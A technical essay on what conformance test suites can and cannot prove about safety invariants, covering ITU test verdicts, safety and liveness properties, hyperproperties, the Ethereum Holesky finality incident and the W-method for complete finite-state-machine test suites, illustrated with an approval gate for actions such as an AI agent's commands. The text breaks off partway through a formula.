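# What conformance test suites can and cannot establish about safety invariants

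## What a conformance test suite is and what a pass means

A conformance test suite is a finite set of tests, each with an expected result, that engineers use to judge whether a product behaves as its specification requires. Standards bodies publish suites for telephone equipment and network protocols, among other things. Vendors run them before a release, and buyers ask to see the results.

Specifications often make claims about every possible run of a product, for example that no payment ever leaves a bank without an approval. A test suite covers only a finite number of runs, so anyone who infers such a claim from a pass is relying on something besides the tests, such as an assumption about how the product works internally.

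### The basic terms, on a small example

An approval gate is a device or program that carries out an action only after approval. The action could be a bank transfer, a database deletion or a command from an AI agent. The gate has two states, Locked and Approved. It starts in Locked and accepts two inputs, approve and run.

| State | Input | What the gate does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | run | refuses | Locked |
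| Locked | approve | accepts the approval | Approved |
| Approved | run | carries out the action | Locked |
| Approved | approve | nothing new | Approved |

This table is the gate's specification. It defines what the gate must do but not how. An implementation is what somebody builds from the specification, such as a program on a server. The program may have many more internal states than the table, and it may contain mistakes.

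A test case consists of inputs and an expected result, such as "start the gate, send run, expect a refusal." The tester compares the actual result with the expected one and assigns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. A trace is the record of one execution. A trace of the gate might be "approve, run (executed), run (refused)."

An invariant is a condition that holds in every state a system can reach. The gate's invariant is that each execution uses up an approval given since the last execution. Approvals do not accumulate, so two in a row allow only one execution. This is a safety invariant because it rules something out and does not guarantee that anything will happen.

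To show that the table has this invariant, we can keep a note beside the gate that reads "fresh" if an approval has arrived since the last execution and "used" otherwise. At the start, the gate is Locked and the note reads "used". The input approve always puts the gate in Approved and changes the note to "fresh". An execution returns them to Locked and "used", and a refused run changes neither. So the note reads "fresh" whenever the gate is in Approved, which is the only state in which it executes. This argument holds for input sequences of any length, but it covers only the table. A programmer can still implement the table incorrectly, and testing is the usual way to find out.

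### From vendors' claims to an international standard

Standardized conformance testing developed around network protocols, the rules that fix which messages two machines exchange and in what order. In the 1980s, standards bodies were writing a family of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) so that computers from different manufacturers could exchange mail or files. A shared standard does not guarantee this by itself, because two engineering teams can interpret the same text differently, and a buyer cannot tell from a brochure whether they did.

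Industry began to share the work of conformance testing. According to Tech Monitor, the Corporation for Open Systems, a non-profit US cooperative, and Britain's National Computing Centre were building a protocol tester in the late 1980s with the National Physical Laboratory, British Telecom, DEC, IBM UK and ICL. Companies would buy the tester to use on their own premises, and the two organisations would continue to offer formal conformance testing. By then Britain had spent two to three million pounds on OSI test equipment.

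A common tester is of limited use unless people agree on what counts as a test and what a result means. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) first approved such an agreement in 1988, as Recommendation X.290, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published their edition, ISO/IEC 9646-1, in 1991. The versions cited below are ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1994) and the technically aligned ITU version (1995). Governments took an interest as buyers. The US standards institute, NIST (1991), set up a register of products that conformed to GOSIP, the federal government's selection of OSI protocols, and accredited the laboratories that tested them.

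Internet protocols displaced most OSI protocols, but the method developed for testing OSI protocols remains in use. A reference list at ITU shows that the protocol test suites for 5G phones cite ISO/IEC 9646-1, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2026) still helps its committees write conformance tests for new standards.

Conformance testing had a commercial aim. According to ITU, it exists to raise the probability that different implementations can work together, but it does not guarantee that they will. Two conforming products may still fail to interwork fully, so ITU recommends also testing them against each other. The method was not designed to establish that a bad event can never occur, although the specifications it tests against can contain requirements of that form, since ITU allows a requirement to state what a product must not do.

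### How an assessment runs

An assessment begins with the supplier filling in a questionnaire called the implementation conformance statement, which lists the product's capabilities and options. A second form gives the laboratory practical details, such as addresses and timer values. The laboratory checks the conformance statement against the specification's rules about which capabilities must be present, then uses both forms to select the tests that apply.

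The supplier's own statement thus affects what is tested. Capability tests, which check that claimed functions exist, cover the mandatory capabilities and the optional ones that the supplier declares, but not the optional ones that the supplier declares absent. If the specification of the gate allowed an optional emergency override, and the supplier marked it "not supported" while the code for it was still in the product, the capability tests would not check for it.

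The tests exist in two forms, abstract and executable. A standards committee writes the abstract test suite, which does not depend on any particular test equipment. Each abstract test case has a stated purpose, usually tied to a single requirement, and assigns a verdict to each outcome its writers foresaw. It has up to three parts: a preamble that brings the product into the test's starting state, a body that does the testing, and a postamble that returns the product to a stable state. Engineers then turn the abstract suite into an executable one that runs on real equipment. The laboratory runs the selected tests and logs every input and output so that others can check the verdicts afterwards.

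ITU also wants each test case to be independent, meaning that a laboratory can run it on its own, starting and finishing in an idle state unaffected by earlier tests. Independence makes results reproducible and keeps one failure from affecting later tests. But it also gives faults that build up over a long history little chance to appear, unless somebody deliberately writes a long test.

During a run, the tester treats the product as a black box, sending inputs and observing outputs only at what the standard calls points of control and observation. Ideally, the protocol software has one such point on the network side and one on the user side. Many products offer no access on the user side, so the tester works from the network alone and cannot see what passes between the protocol software and its user.

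ETSI's *Private Integrated Services Network (PISN)* (2002), a test suite for cordless phones on company networks, has three points where the tester both acts and observes. A fourth point carries instructions to a human operator, who then does something with the equipment, and events at this point never count towards a verdict. ETSI also marks one test purpose as untestable because the test system cannot control the event in which the phone's user receives something. The requirement behind that purpose still applies, even though the suite has no test for it.

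The choice of observation point is important when testing an approval gate. A tester who can see the gate's reply, "refused", but not the bank account behind it can check only the reply, not whether money left the account.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

ITU's definitions of the verdicts are not mirror images of each other.

| Verdict | What the laboratory observed | What follows about the implementation |
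|---|---|---|
| Fail | The run demonstrates non-conformance with a requirement under test, or contains an event that violates the specification | It does not conform |
| Pass | The run gives evidence of conformance with the requirement under test, and no violating event turned up | It behaved correctly in this run |
| Inconclusive | The run supports neither of the other verdicts | Nothing either way |

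The difference between "demonstrates" and "gives evidence of" follows from what conformance means. ITU defines correct behaviour run by run: in one instance of communication, a system's behaviour must belong to the set of behaviours that the specification permits. Call the set of permitted traces P, and the set of all traces that the implementation can produce I. Leaving aside the rules about which capabilities a product must have, the implementation conforms if

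I ⊆ P,

that is, if everything it can do is permitted. A test campaign observes a finite set T of traces, all of them members of I, and checks whether T ⊆ P. If a single trace in T lies outside P, then I is not contained in P and the matter is settled. If every trace in T lies inside P, the campaign has settled the matter for T, and the rest of I remains unexamined.

A fail shows that a product doesn't conform only if the test itself is correct. Test cases sometimes contain errors, and the standard has a separate result for these, the test case error, so that they aren't counted against the product. A pass is weaker evidence when a product's behaviour varies from run to run. ITU acknowledges that a laboratory may be unable to run a whole suite twice and observe identical outcomes. For such a product, a pass doesn't establish that the same inputs will produce the same results later.

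The official test report reflects these limits more strictly than a buyer may expect. The template in ETSI's *Methods for Testing and Specification (MTS)* (1994) contains ready-made sentences in which the laboratory strikes out the words that do not apply. At best, the laboratory can report that the implementation "has not been shown by conformance assessment to be non-conforming" and that the test campaign "did not reveal errors". The template has no option for stating that the product conforms. The report also carries a standing notice that a system that has passed every relevant test may still fail to conform, and it limits the results to the particular system, in the configuration and period of the test.

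The favourable wording applies when the supplier's conformance statement is consistent with the specification and the results contain no fail verdicts. It still applies if some verdicts are inconclusive, or if the laboratory could not complete some of the selected tests because the tests were defective. These cases appear in the detailed results, so a reader has to check the table of test cases to find out how much the laboratory tested.

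### The limits that the standard itself admits

According to the introduction that ISO/IEC and ITU share, most protocols are too complex to test exhaustively, for both technical and economic reasons. Testing cannot guarantee conformance, "since it detects errors rather than their absence". Passing a suite gives confidence that the product has the required capabilities and behaves correctly in representative instances of communication. That confidence depends on the judgment of the suite's writers, who decide which instances represent the others.

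The method does not cover several things a safety engineer would want to know. It does not assess robustness or reliability, or judge how a system works internally. It can prove things about the protocol's logical design only indirectly, so a product can conform perfectly to an unsafe protocol. ISO/IEC and ITU treat certification, an authority's formal statement that a product has passed an evaluation, as an administrative procedure that may follow testing, and they leave it out of scope. But they warn anyone who plans to use the test methods for certification to consider their limitations carefully.

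When a laboratory needs a definite yes or no on one particular requirement, the ITU standard provides for conformance resolution tests, which may use the product's own debugging facilities or force internal events that no standardized test can trigger. These tests differ from system to system, so ITU does not standardize them, and it considers them unsuitable for judging overall conformance.

The phrase about errors and their absence echoes a remark made some twenty years earlier by Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist at Eindhoven. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he wrote that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" He drew this conclusion from a calculation, though people usually quote the line as a quip. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications,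 about 18 million billion, and each took some tens of microseconds. At twenty microseconds apiece, trying them all would take more than 11,000 years.

A tester can therefore only sample, and Dijkstra objected that sampling may leave whole classes of critical cases untested. The multiplier will perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so all of them have to be right. He concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box. In his shorter text *Structured programming*, he applied this to software and argued that a proof of correctness should depend only on the text of the program.

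Dijkstra's "never" is too strong if taken literally. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that testing every input of a function proves it correct if the set of inputs is finite, and that Dijkstra knew this. The multiplier had too many possible inputs to test them all. An approval gate has two inputs, so it seems possible to test it exhaustively.

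### Two tests that pass on a broken gate

This plan fails because the gate has a memory. Its response to run depends on earlier inputs, so the tester has to cover sequences of inputs, which can be any length. There are about a million different sequences of twenty inputs and about a million billion of fifty. At a thousand inputs a second, testing every sequence of fifty would take about 1.8 million years.

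In practice somebody picks a few. Two tests suggest themselves at once, because each checks one half of what the gate is for:

1. Start the gate and send run. Expect a refusal.
2. Start the gate and send approve, then run. Expect an execution.

Suppose the programmer forgot the step that returns the gate to Locked after an execution. The first approval then opens the gate permanently. The gate still passes both tests, because it refuses to execute without an approval in the first and executes after an approval in the second. The laboratory can truthfully report that the test campaign revealed no errors. But the gate also allows the trace `approve, run, run`, which contains two executions and only one approval, so the invariant is false.

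Whether the two tests catch this fault can depend on how the laboratory runs them. If it restarts the gate before each test, as the demand for independent tests suggests, both pass in either order. If it skips the restart and happens to run the second test first, the gate is still open when the lone run arrives, so that run executes and the test fails, revealing the fault.

An obvious fix is to add a third test, approve, run, run, in which the last input should be refused. That test catches the gate that never locks again, but not a gate that counts approvals, adding one for each approve and subtracting one for each execution.

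| Inputs after a restart | Specification | Gate that never relocks | Gate that counts approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | refused | refused | refused |
| approve, run | executed | executed | executed |
| approve, run, run | executed, refused | executed, **executed** | executed, refused |
| approve, approve, run, run | executed, refused | executed, **executed** | executed, **executed** |

The counting gate violates the invariant because no approval arrives between the first execution and the second. It is an easy mistake to make, and some people would call it a feature. A fourth test, with the sequence approve, approve, run, run, exposes it. However, a gate that follows the table for its first thousand executions and then sticks open passes all four tests.

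## Which properties a finite test can refute

A long enough test would expose the gate that sticks open after its thousandth execution, but some other faults escape tests of any length. Suppose the gate answers an approved run with "started" and, when the action is complete, with "done". If it sends "started" and then nothing, testers cannot tell whether it has hung or is only slow, however long they wait. Whether a test can refute a claim depends on the form of the claim, and computer scientists have had an exact account of this since 1985.

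### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport introduced the terms safety and liveness informally in 1977. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definition of liveness and a general theorem about both safety and liveness. It models an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. This is the same relation I ⊆ P as before, but with infinite runs.

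A safety property rules out a bad event. P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P,

∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P,

where σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ and β for any infinite continuation. In words, an execution that breaks the property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. The gate's invariant is of this kind. So is the rule that a system must serve requests in the order of their arrival.

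A liveness property demands that a good event happen eventually. P is a liveness property if

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P,

where α is any finite sequence of states and β an infinite continuation. However badly a run has gone so far, it can still turn out well. Termination is a liveness property, and so is the requirement that "done" eventually follows every "started". The definition sets no time limit.

Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. "Every started action leads to exactly one payment" requires that no second payment ever occurs, which is a safety property, and that a first one eventually does, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property in their sense can be split this way. For a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains it, which is the set of executions that never reach a point of no return with respect to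 P. Let L contain every execution except those that are in P̄ but not in P. P is then the intersection of P̄ and L. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence of states has a continuation in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L. If none is, the sequence has already passed a point of no return, so every continuation is outside P̄ and therefore in L.

A tester can use this result to split a requirement and find the part that a test can refute. But a specification's requirements also have to be read together. No gate can satisfy both "the gate eventually stays Locked forever" and "the gate eventually stays Approved forever", but no finite trace refutes either one alone, because both are liveness properties.

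### What a finite trace settles

A single trace that violates a safety property refutes it. But a finite set of correct traces cannot verify the gate's invariant unless the tester can assume something about how the gate is built. If the longest trace has n inputs, a gate that behaves correctly for n inputs after each restart and then opens permanently could produce the same traces. Claims about only the first few steps are an exception. For example, a single test shows whether a deterministic gate refuses a run sent as its first input.

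A finite test can neither prove nor refute a liveness property. By definition, every finite trace has a continuation that satisfies the property, so an hour of silence after "started" does not contradict "eventually done". Under ITU's rules, a fail requires a run that demonstrates non-conformance, so the proper verdict on the silent gate is inconclusive. If "done" does arrive, it shows only that one action finished, and the next may still hang. A model checker can see internal states, so it can refute a liveness property by finding a loop in which the required event never occurs.

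The same boundary limits what an approval gate can enforce at runtime. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyzes gates that check each of an AI agent's actions before it takes effect and must never alter a sequence of actions that complies with the policy. Even with perfect information about each action, such a gate can enforce only policies that are safety properties. Ray's example of a policy it cannot enforce is "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot undo the payment. If it blocks the payment, it alters runs in which the confirmation would have come. A mechanism that holds the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the policy, but it delays compliant payments.

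### Deadlines, silence and fairness

Engineers still need to test that systems make progress, so they test something else in place of the liveness property.

The simplest substitute for "eventually done" is a deadline. "Done follows every started within five seconds" is a safety property, because five seconds without "done" is a bad event that no later message can undo, so the tester can assign a fail. But the deadline is a stronger requirement. A gate that always finishes after eight seconds satisfies "eventually done" and fails the test. If the specification contains no deadline, somebody has to choose one, and a supplier can reasonably object that the test adds a requirement. The tester's clock also measures delays in the network and the test equipment.

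A second approach treats silence as something a tester can observe. Tretmans, in *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence*, developed a theory of this kind for products that accept any input at any time. Quiescence is a state in which the product will send nothing more until it receives another input. The theory records it in the trace as a special output, usually written δ. An implementation i conforms to a specification s, in the relation later called ioco (for input-output conformance), if

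out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

for every trace σ that the specification allows, including traces that contain δ. Here "out" means the set of outputs possible after σ, with silence counted among them. Without δ, a gate that never sent anything would conform to every specification, because its set of outputs would always be empty. With δ, the gate that stops after "started" violates the specification, since only "done" may follow.

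In theory, quiescence lasts until the next input. A tester has to declare the product silent after some finite wait, which can produce a false fail or a false pass. With a five-second timeout, the eight-second gate fails although it would have finished. After a refused run, silence is the correct behaviour, so if a faulty gate carries out the refused action eight seconds later, the tester has already recorded a pass.

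A system can also fail to make progress without falling silent. Suppose the specification lets the gate send any number of "working" messages before "done". A gate that sends "working" every second forever is never silent and never sends a forbidden output, so it conforms in Tretmans's sense even though it never finishes. Tretmans proved that his method of generating tests is sound, meaning that no correct implementation fails, and exhaustive, meaning that every incorrect one fails some test. The proof concerns quiescence as the theory defines it and does not validate the timeout. An exhaustive suite may contain infinitely many tests.

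| Gate | "Eventually done" | Test with a five-second deadline | Test with a five-second silence timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes after 3 seconds | true | pass | pass |
| Finishes after 8 seconds, silent until then | true | fail | fail |
| Hangs after "started" | false | fail | fail |
| Sends "working" every second forever | false | fail | pass |
| Works 1,000 times, then hangs | false | pass, if the test is shorter | pass, if the test is shorter |

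Designers use a third device, the fairness assumption, when progress depends on something outside the product. Suppose the gate sends its payment order over a network that sometimes loses messages, and repeats the order until the bank confirms it. If the network loses every message, the action never finishes, through no fault of the gate. The specification may therefore require the action to finish eventually only if a message sent repeatedly eventually gets through. That condition is itself a liveness property of the network, so no finite test can refute it, and a supplier can blame the network for any hang, however long. Testers make a similar assumption when a product behaves differently from run to run. They repeat a test and trust that every possible behaviour will eventually occur, though the assumption does not establish how many repetitions are enough.

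Some specifications for AI agents use "liveness" in a different sense. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, the requirements page for a toolkit that controls agents, requires every trust handshake between agents to include a liveness proof and requires stale proofs to be rejected. Such a proof is evidence that the other party is currently active, but not that it will ever answer a request. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, "no handshake succeeds with a stale proof" is a safety property, and a single handshake can refute it. A buyer who sees "liveness" on a list of passed tests should find out which sense was tested.

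### Claims about several runs at once

Alpern and Schneider's theorem covers requirements that each run meets or breaks on its own. Many security requirements can't be judged one run at a time. Suppose the gate stores a secret approval code, each refusal contains a public reference number, and the requirement is that the code must not influence anything the public can see. In one run the code is 4711 and the reference number is 47. The number matches the code's first two digits, but a gate that always prints 47 would produce the same trace and leak nothing. The same argument works for any single trace, so no single run can refute the requirement.

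The tester then restarts the gate, changes the code to 9302, sends the same public inputs and receives the number 93. Together, the two runs refute the claim that the public output depends only on public inputs.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such requirements a general theory. They model a system as the set T of all its traces. An ordinary property is a set P of permitted traces, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set H of permitted systems, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. The verdict on one trace can then depend on which other traces the system has. One of their examples, observational determinism, is a condition on pairs:

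∀t, t′ ∈ T: t[0] =ₗ t′[0] ⇒ t ≈ₗ t′.

If two runs look the same to a public user at the start, they must keep looking the same. We can count the gate's list of public inputs as part of its starting state. Clarkson and Schneider's version of this requirement lets one run stop earlier than the other. A gate that hangs only when the code begins with 4 would therefore not violate it, even though an observer could learn something from the hang.

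Comparing pairs of runs works because the condition forbids two runs from existing together. Other information-flow policies require that a further run exist, and comparing pairs cannot refute these. If the gate draws its reference numbers at random, getting 47 in one run and 93 in another is no evidence of a leak. Generalized noninterference, a policy designed for systems that behave unpredictably, requires that for any two runs there be a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. Here, the third run would have the code 4711 and the number 93. A tester who has not seen this run cannot rule out that it would appear on the next attempt, so no finite set of observed runs can refute the policy, as is also the case with liveness.

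Performance targets can also be hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a mean response time below one second over all executions. One very slow run does not violate this target, because enough fast runs can keep the mean below one second. A finite sample supports only a statistical conclusion about the mean.

A suite can compare two runs if it is designed to do so. Standardized test cases are independent and each receives its own verdict, so both runs must be in the same test case, with a restart between them. The tester must also be able to set the secret while holding everything else constant. A pass covers only the pairs compared. Ten thousand runs are enough for every four-digit code, but only for one sequence of public inputs. This method suits a requirement in Microsoft's toolkit that the same input under the same policy always produce the same decision.

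### The loss of finality on Holesky

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers extend block by block. Validators, participants who have staked the network's currency (ETH), vote on the blocks. Each validator relies on an execution client, a program that processes transactions, and a consensus client, which handles the votes. Separate teams write competing versions of both to a common specification, and they try upgrades on test networks first.

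A block is final when the network can no longer revert it in normal operation. Finality takes two rounds of voting, justification and finalization, each of which needs two thirds of the stake. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of Ethereum's finality mechanism, the process takes 12 to 15 minutes on average and 19 at most. "New blocks eventually become final" is a liveness property, and it depends on the assumption that more than two thirds of the network is honest and online.

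The Pectra upgrade reached the Holesky test network on 24 February 2025. Two weeks earlier, *Client testing call #24, February 10, 2025* (2025) recorded that a smaller network for developers was stable, had about 95 percent of validators participating, and showed no large unknown issues. Most clients passed every test in Hive, Ethereum's shared test system, and all the teams present agreed to go ahead. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) reported that Pectra was already active on Ephemery, a test network that resets every 28 days.

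The fault was in the setting for the deposit contract's address. Pectra moved the handling of new validators' deposits to the execution clients, which cut the waiting time from about nine hours to thirteen minutes, so the clients had to know the address of the contract that receives deposits. Before Pectra, they did not need to treat that contract as special, as Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation explained in a post reproduced by ForkLog. The specification gave the address only for the main network, according to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses*, and the client Besu defaulted to that address when it had no other. Geth had no deposit address set for Holesky at all, according to its developers' account in the teams' own *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*. A third client, Nethermind, was also misconfigured.

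Nine minutes after the upgrade, users began to report invalid blocks. Beiko and Havel (2025), in *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem*, reproduce an error message with two checksums that should have been equal. One is the SHA-256 checksum of empty data, so one side had found no deposits or other requests in the block and the other had found some. Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted the block. Only a minority of validators used Erigon and Reth, which correctly rejected it.

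The invalid chain then came close to being finalized. ChainSafe, which develops the Lodestar consensus client, reports in its *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* that 71 percent of the eligible stake voted to justify the chain. An unrelated bug had kept some of ChainSafe's own validators offline, and the company thinks this may have helped prevent finalization. At 23:24 UTC it shut down all its validators, as the developers of Lighthouse, another consensus client, had already done. These operators gave up progress to protect the safety property that the network never finalizes an invalid block.

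The execution teams quickly corrected the address, but the network did not recover. Validators that had voted for the bad chain risked a penalty for contradictory votes if they switched. Consensus clients followed the justified chain, so even repaired machines had trouble joining the valid one. Without finality, clients also could not discard old data. Beiko and Havel mention a machine that used more than 300 gigabytes of memory, and Seri-Levi, in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, reports that Lighthouse's disk use grew from roughly 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte. On 28 February the teams tried to get enough validators to switch at once and accept the penalties, but they did not reach the threshold.

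Holesky finalized again on 10 March at 19:21 UTC, just under fourteen days after the upgrade. By then, many validators had lost their places through inactivity penalties. Beiko (2025) estimated in *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* that removing them would take about a year, and the estimate in the later post-mortem was about a year and a half. The backlog made it impractical to test how validators join and leave, so the developers launched a replacement network, Hoodi.

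Holesky never violated the formal property "new blocks eventually become final", because they did become final on 10 March. The assumption behind the property had also failed, since most of the stake had followed an invalid chain. But the network missed every useful deadline, taking more than a thousand times as long to reach finality as in the slowest normal case. The 95 percent participation on the developers' network was evidence about a healthy network and could not show how the clients would behave after two weeks without finality. Beiko and Havel say that nobody had tested the clients under such conditions.

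The fault that started the incident was much easier to test for. "A client never accepts an invalid block" is a safety property, and one test could have refuted it for Geth by loading the Holesky settings, submitting a block that contains a deposit but declares none, and expecting a rejection. Comparing clients would also have worked. If two clients give different answers to the same block under the same settings, at least one is wrong, so the tester doesn't need an expected result. The teams had no procedure for comparing their settings in this way. *SpecTrum* (2026) compares consensus clients by feeding them generated inputs. In one case, when a list of validators' participation was too short, Lighthouse ignored the validators without an entry, while two other clients counted them as absent. Disagreements of this type can split the chain or stall finality.

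Nine days after the Holesky upgrade, Pectra caused a different problem on another test network, Sepolia. The deposit contract there produced 32-byte records where Geth expected 576 bytes, and the resulting error led Geth to build empty blocks. *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* (Beiko, 2025) reports that validators restored normal throughput the same day. Hive now has tests for this case. *Pectra Hive Remaining Failures Mainnet Clients* lists twenty that Geth still failed before Pectra reached the main network. Geth correctly rejected the invalid blocks but gave the wrong error, and the list marks these failures as acceptable.

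After Holesky, the execution teams began adding a command that lets operators read and check a client's settings. Several consensus teams asked for regular test networks that deliberately lose finality. Such a network can show whether clients recover within a week from one particular kind of breakdown, but it cannot verify that they always recover. The test is still limited by the choice of breakdown. In December 2025, the consensus client Prysm had a bug on the main network that its developers, Offchain Labs, had not seen in testing. The bug appeared only on a large network with many validators out of sync, and Offchain Labs proposed adding misbehaving machines to test networks of similar size.

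## Finite suites that are complete under an assumption about the implementation

A single failing test can refute the gate's invariant, but passing tests cannot establish it unless the tester knows something about how the gate works internally. Since the 1950s, researchers have therefore explicitly assumed that the implementation belongs to a certain set of machines, then worked out which tests would show whether it meets its specification. Most of this work concerns finite state machines, which have finitely many states and respond to each input with an output and a move to the next state, as the gate's table does. If the assumption is true, a finite suite can prove that the implementation follows its specification for input sequences of any length, including untested ones.

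### Why every suite needs an assumption

Vaandrager and Melse explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2025) why no finite suite is complete by itself. A machine can follow any specification throughout the longest test and then deviate, like the gate that opens once that test is over. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026), which is about programs that infer a model of a product from its responses, starts from the same fact.

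The deviating machine is easy to build because it needs only a counter, and twenty bits of memory can count to a million. This kind of fault can also arise by accident, since programs keep counters for ordinary reasons, such as limiting retries, and a counter can overflow.

The tester therefore has to rule out some machines in advance. The fault domain is the set of machines, correct and faulty, to which the tester assumes the real one belongs. A suite T is complete for a specification S and a fault domain U if, for every machine M in U,

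M passes T ⇔ M and S give the same outputs for every input sequence.

The most common choice for U is the set of all machines with at most m states. Only states that a tester could tell apart by some sequence of inputs count towards m. A correct program for the approval gate has two such states, even if it runs on a server with gigabytes of memory.

Completeness depends on other assumptions besides the limit on states. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) requires a reliable reset before each test. The basic theory also requires that the machine always respond to the same sequence in the same way, and that the tester know every input the machine accepts. A gate with a secret maintenance command is therefore outside the fault domain, no matter how few states it has.

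### The W-method

Two researchers, Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978, independently found a way to construct a complete suite for this fault domain. Their construction is now called the W-method. Suppose the specification has n states, all of them reachable and no two of them equivalent, and the implementation has at most m. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a state cover V, which contains one input sequence for each state of the specification, leading there from the start. For the gate, the empty sequence leads to Locked and approve leads to Approved.
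2. Extend each of these sequences by every possible input sequence of length 0 to m − n + 1.
3. Extend each result by every sequence in a set W of distinguishing sequences. Any two states of the specification must respond differently to at least one of them. For the gate, run is enough, because Locked refuses it and Approved executes it.

If I is the set of inputs and the dot stands for joining sequences together, the suite is

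T = V · I^(≤ m−n+1) · W.

The specification supplies the expected outputs.

The proof that this suite is complete uses a counting argument. It follows *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2021), which proves a related theorem. Suppose an implementation with at most m states passes the suite but gives a wrong output at the end of some longer sequence. Of all the ways to write such a sequence as v followed by τ, with v in V, choose one with the shortest τ. This τ must have more than m − n + 1 inputs, because otherwise the suite would have exposed the error.

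We now list the n sequences in V, along with v followed by the first input of τ, v followed by the first two, and so on up to the first m − n + 1. The list has m + 1 entries, but the implementation has at most m states, so two entries lead it to the same state. The suite applied W after both, and the implementation responded identically. Since it passed, these responses were correct, so both entries must also lead the specification to the same state.

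At least one of the two entries uses part of τ, because the sequences in V lead the specification to different states. We now replace the entry that uses more of τ, at the beginning of the wrong sequence, with the other entry. Both machines reach the same states as before, so the remaining inputs lead to the same error. But the new wrong sequence has a shorter τ, which contradicts our choice of a wrong sequence with the shortest τ. Hence there is no wrong sequence.

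The gate's table has the invariant, by the earlier argument with the "fresh" and "used" note. If an implementation of the gate has at most m states and passes the suite, it behaves exactly like the table, so it has the invariant too.

*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to nondeterministic automata, where one input can lead to several states, and to weighted automata, which attach numbers to their transitions.

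### What extra states cost

Let k = m − n be the number of extra states that the tester allows the gate to have. Tests that only repeat the beginning of a longer test are unnecessary. The remaining tests that start with approve have k + 3 inputs. The last input is always run, and the k + 1 inputs in between can each be approve or run, so there are 2^(k+1) of these tests. The tests that start with run are one input shorter, and there are 2^k of them. The total is 3 · 2^k tests.

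| Extra states allowed | Tests | Inputs in the longest test | Time at 1,000 inputs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | under a second |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | under a second |
| 10 | 3,072 | 13 | 39 seconds |
| 20 | 3,145,728 | 23 | 20 hours |
| 30 | 3,221,225,472 | 33 | 3.3 years |

If the implementation is assumed to have no extra states, the three tests are "run, run", "approve, approve, run" and "approve, run, run". The last one catches the gate that never locks again. The gate that counts approvals passes all three because it needs at least one extra state, in which it holds two approvals. Allowing one extra state doubles the suite to six tests, including "approve, approve, run, run", the sequence that exposes the counting gate.

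Suppose a gate opens without approval after 20 consecutive refusals, so that the twenty-first run executes. This gate has 22 states, one locked state for each number of refusals from 0 to 20 plus the Approved state. That is 20 more than the table has, and the suite guaranteed to expose the fault contains about 3.1 million tests.

A tester who suspected this particular fault could expose it with one test, by sending run 21 times. The guarantee requires many tests because it also covers every other machine with up to 20 extra states. One such machine behaves like a combination lock and misbehaves only after one particular sequence of 20 approvals and runs. There are about a million such sequences, and a suite that omits the right one will miss the fault. Edward Moore used combination locks as an example when he started this line of research in 1956.

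No method can avoid this growth. Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, give the number of tests in the W-method as at most proportional to n² · |I|^(m−n+1), where |I| is the number of inputs. The exponential factor comes from trying all sequences of length m − n + 1, which they call unavoidable. Later methods mostly cut down on the distinguishing sequences, and none improves on the W-method in the worst case.

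The assumption about the number of states is therefore the weak point. Vaandrager and Melse point out that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs typically has no sensible way to limit m to a small number, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. Four such variables can turn the gate's two states into 32, and a suite that allows for those 30 extra states would take more than three years to run. The gate that sticks open after its thousandth execution has about 2,000 extra states, so the number of tests in its suite would have about 600 digits.

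The W-method also requires the tester to be able to send any sequence of inputs. Many components receive their inputs from another component that never produces certain sequences. For this case, Larrauri and Bloem define completeness relative to what the other component can send. Suppose the gate sits behind a web form that disables the "run" button until an approval arrives. Passing a suite that is complete in this setting shows that the gate behaves correctly behind this form. If the company later connects the gate directly to an AI agent, the agent can send sequences that the form never produced, and the earlier result does not cover them.

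### Extra states close to known ones

In 1964 Frederick Hennie, who worked on testing electronic circuits, noted that tests needed further work to handle an appreciable increase in the number of states. Vaandrager and Melse address this by limiting the distance to the extra states instead of their number. Let A be a set of access sequences, typically a state cover of the specification. Their fault domain contains every machine in which each state can be reached by a sequence from A followed by at most k further inputs. A suite is k-A-complete if it detects every faulty machine in this domain, as well as every machine in which two different access sequences lead to equivalent states.

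This domain is much larger than the usual one. If the specification has n states and l inputs, its machines can have up to

n + (1 + l + … + l^(k−1)) · (nl − n + 1)

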